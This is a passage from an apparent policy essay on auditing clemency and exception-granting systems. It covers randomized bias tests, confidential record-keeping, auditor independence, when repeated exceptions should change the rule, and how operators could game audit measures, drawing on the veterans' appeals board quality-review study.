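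The auditor can test the last explanation by removing the letterhead and asking other reviewers to decide the same petitions. If the gap hardly changes, the letterhead probably wasn't the cause. To test whether legal help makes a difference, the agency could offer it to a random half of the applicants who want it. If 24 percent of that half succeed and 16 percent of the rest do, the offer raised the success rate, and people with equally good cases are losing because they can't afford a lawyer.

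An agency can't assign race or wealth at random, so comparing outcomes by race or wealth gives weaker evidence of bias than a randomized test would. A racial gap among applicants with similar records is a good reason to investigate, but the files may contain relevant facts that the auditor could not measure. A gap that disappears after statistical adjustment doesn't prove that the reviewers were fair, either. If guards write up Black prisoners more readily, adjusting for disciplinary records, which look neutral, will hide the guards' bias. The auditor should publish the gap before and after adjustment.

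Usually only a few petitioners have political backing. If six out of ten such petitioners succeed when the overall success rate is 20 percent, the chance of a result at least that good by luck is less than 1 in 100. This isn't proof of favouritism, since the politicians may have supported only strong petitions, but someone should read all ten files. Barkow and Osler want a federal clemency board to watch for racial disparities, and note that the existing process favoured applicants backed by members of Congress. They also want the board to track people after release. The public now hears mainly about those who reoffend, and rarely about the many who find work and cause no trouble.

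Their proposal also suggests a way around Barkow's earlier objection, because a board that studies its results doesn't need to write a procedure that determines whom it forgives.

### Records, privacy and the choice of auditor

ACUS recommends recording who worked on each case, its history, the issues it raised and how the agency resolved them. A clemency channel should also record the main reason for the decision and whether the petitioner complained of an error, asked for an exception or sought mercy. It should log whether the petitioner had help and whether any politician, donor or senior official contacted the reviewers.

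Most of this information should stay confidential. Pell's petition describes her husband's violence, and in a small city her neighbours could recognise her without her name. The city could publish totals by ground and outcome, leave out any group of fewer than ten people, and print a few typical decisions with the identifying details changed. Applicants could give their race and income on a separate form that goes to the auditor but not to the reviewers. Outside researchers could study the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

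The auditor should not work for the operator or the review panel. ACUS says that people who check decisions must be free from pressure by those whose work they check. A legislature's audit office or an inspector general can meet that condition. Some criteria in Obama's clemency initiative stayed unpublished until an inspector general revealed them. Two cities could audit each other more cheaply, but, like transplant reviewers, each might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment.

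Auditors should be able to send a wrongful refusal back for a new decision. They should be able to cancel a grant only for fraud or bribery, because reviewers who expect auditors to undo their generous decisions will make fewer of them.

### When exceptions should change the rule

ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation, as the liver transplant committee does with its scores.

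Auditors need to know the share of petitions granted as well as the number. Suppose Pell's city grants 50 of 60 petitions about evictions caused by domestic violence and 50 of 1,000 petitions about serious illness. Reviewers accept the first ground about 83 percent of the time, so the city could build it into the formula. They refuse 95 percent of petitions on the second, so an automatic allowance for illness would help many people whom they would have turned down.

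A reasonable trigger might be 20 grants on one ground in a year, if reviewers grant at least two-thirds of the petitions that raise it. The city would then have 90 days to change the formula or explain publicly why it won't. The change could be small, such as asking every applicant with an eviction what caused it.

If the system uses machine learning, it would be better to add the missing information and test the new version on the random sample of refusals than to retrain it on successful petitions, which would fit it mostly to people who know how to petition. The change has failed if people keep winning exceptions on the same ground at the same rate.

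Patterns in clemency petitions can also expose problems in how prosecutors use their discretion. Barkow and Osler cite figures on a law that lets federal prosecutors seek longer mandatory sentences for repeat drug offenders. In six districts, more than 75 percent of eligible defendants received the increase, while in eight districts none did. A clemency board that noticed many petitions from the harsher districts could tell the president, who could then change instructions to prosecutors as well as shorten sentences.

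### How to pass an audit without improving

For over a decade, staff lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits, checked a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare decisions that had this check with decisions that didn't, and found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won.

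The board advertised a 94 percent accuracy rate. David Ames, who used to run its quality review office and helped write the study, called this "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). The programme was supposed to correct errors and also produce the score, but every error the lawyers flagged made the score worse. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus conclude that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later found that the board still decided itself which errors counted and had not fully assessed what caused the common ones.

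An operator could manipulate each of the measures proposed here in a similar way.

| Measure | How an operator could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Grant rates by reviewer | Press everyone towards the average, or steer hard cases to one person | The auditor controls the random assignment, and nobody sets a target rate |
| Agreement between reviewers | Tell everyone to refuse when in doubt | Outsiders decide some of the files |
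| Errors among unappealed refusals | Count only arithmetic mistakes, or relabel refusals as "incomplete" applications | The auditor defines an error and samples every closed file |
| Gaps between groups | Stop collecting data on race, or talk weak applicants out of filing | The law requires the data, and the auditor also samples abandoned applications |
| Similar grants | Describe the same ground in different words | The auditor sorts the reasons independently |

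The veterans' board was right to choose cases for checking at random, because this let researchers tell whether the checks made any difference. An agency that audits a random share of its decisions before issuing them can repeat that comparison every year and replace a check that has no effect.
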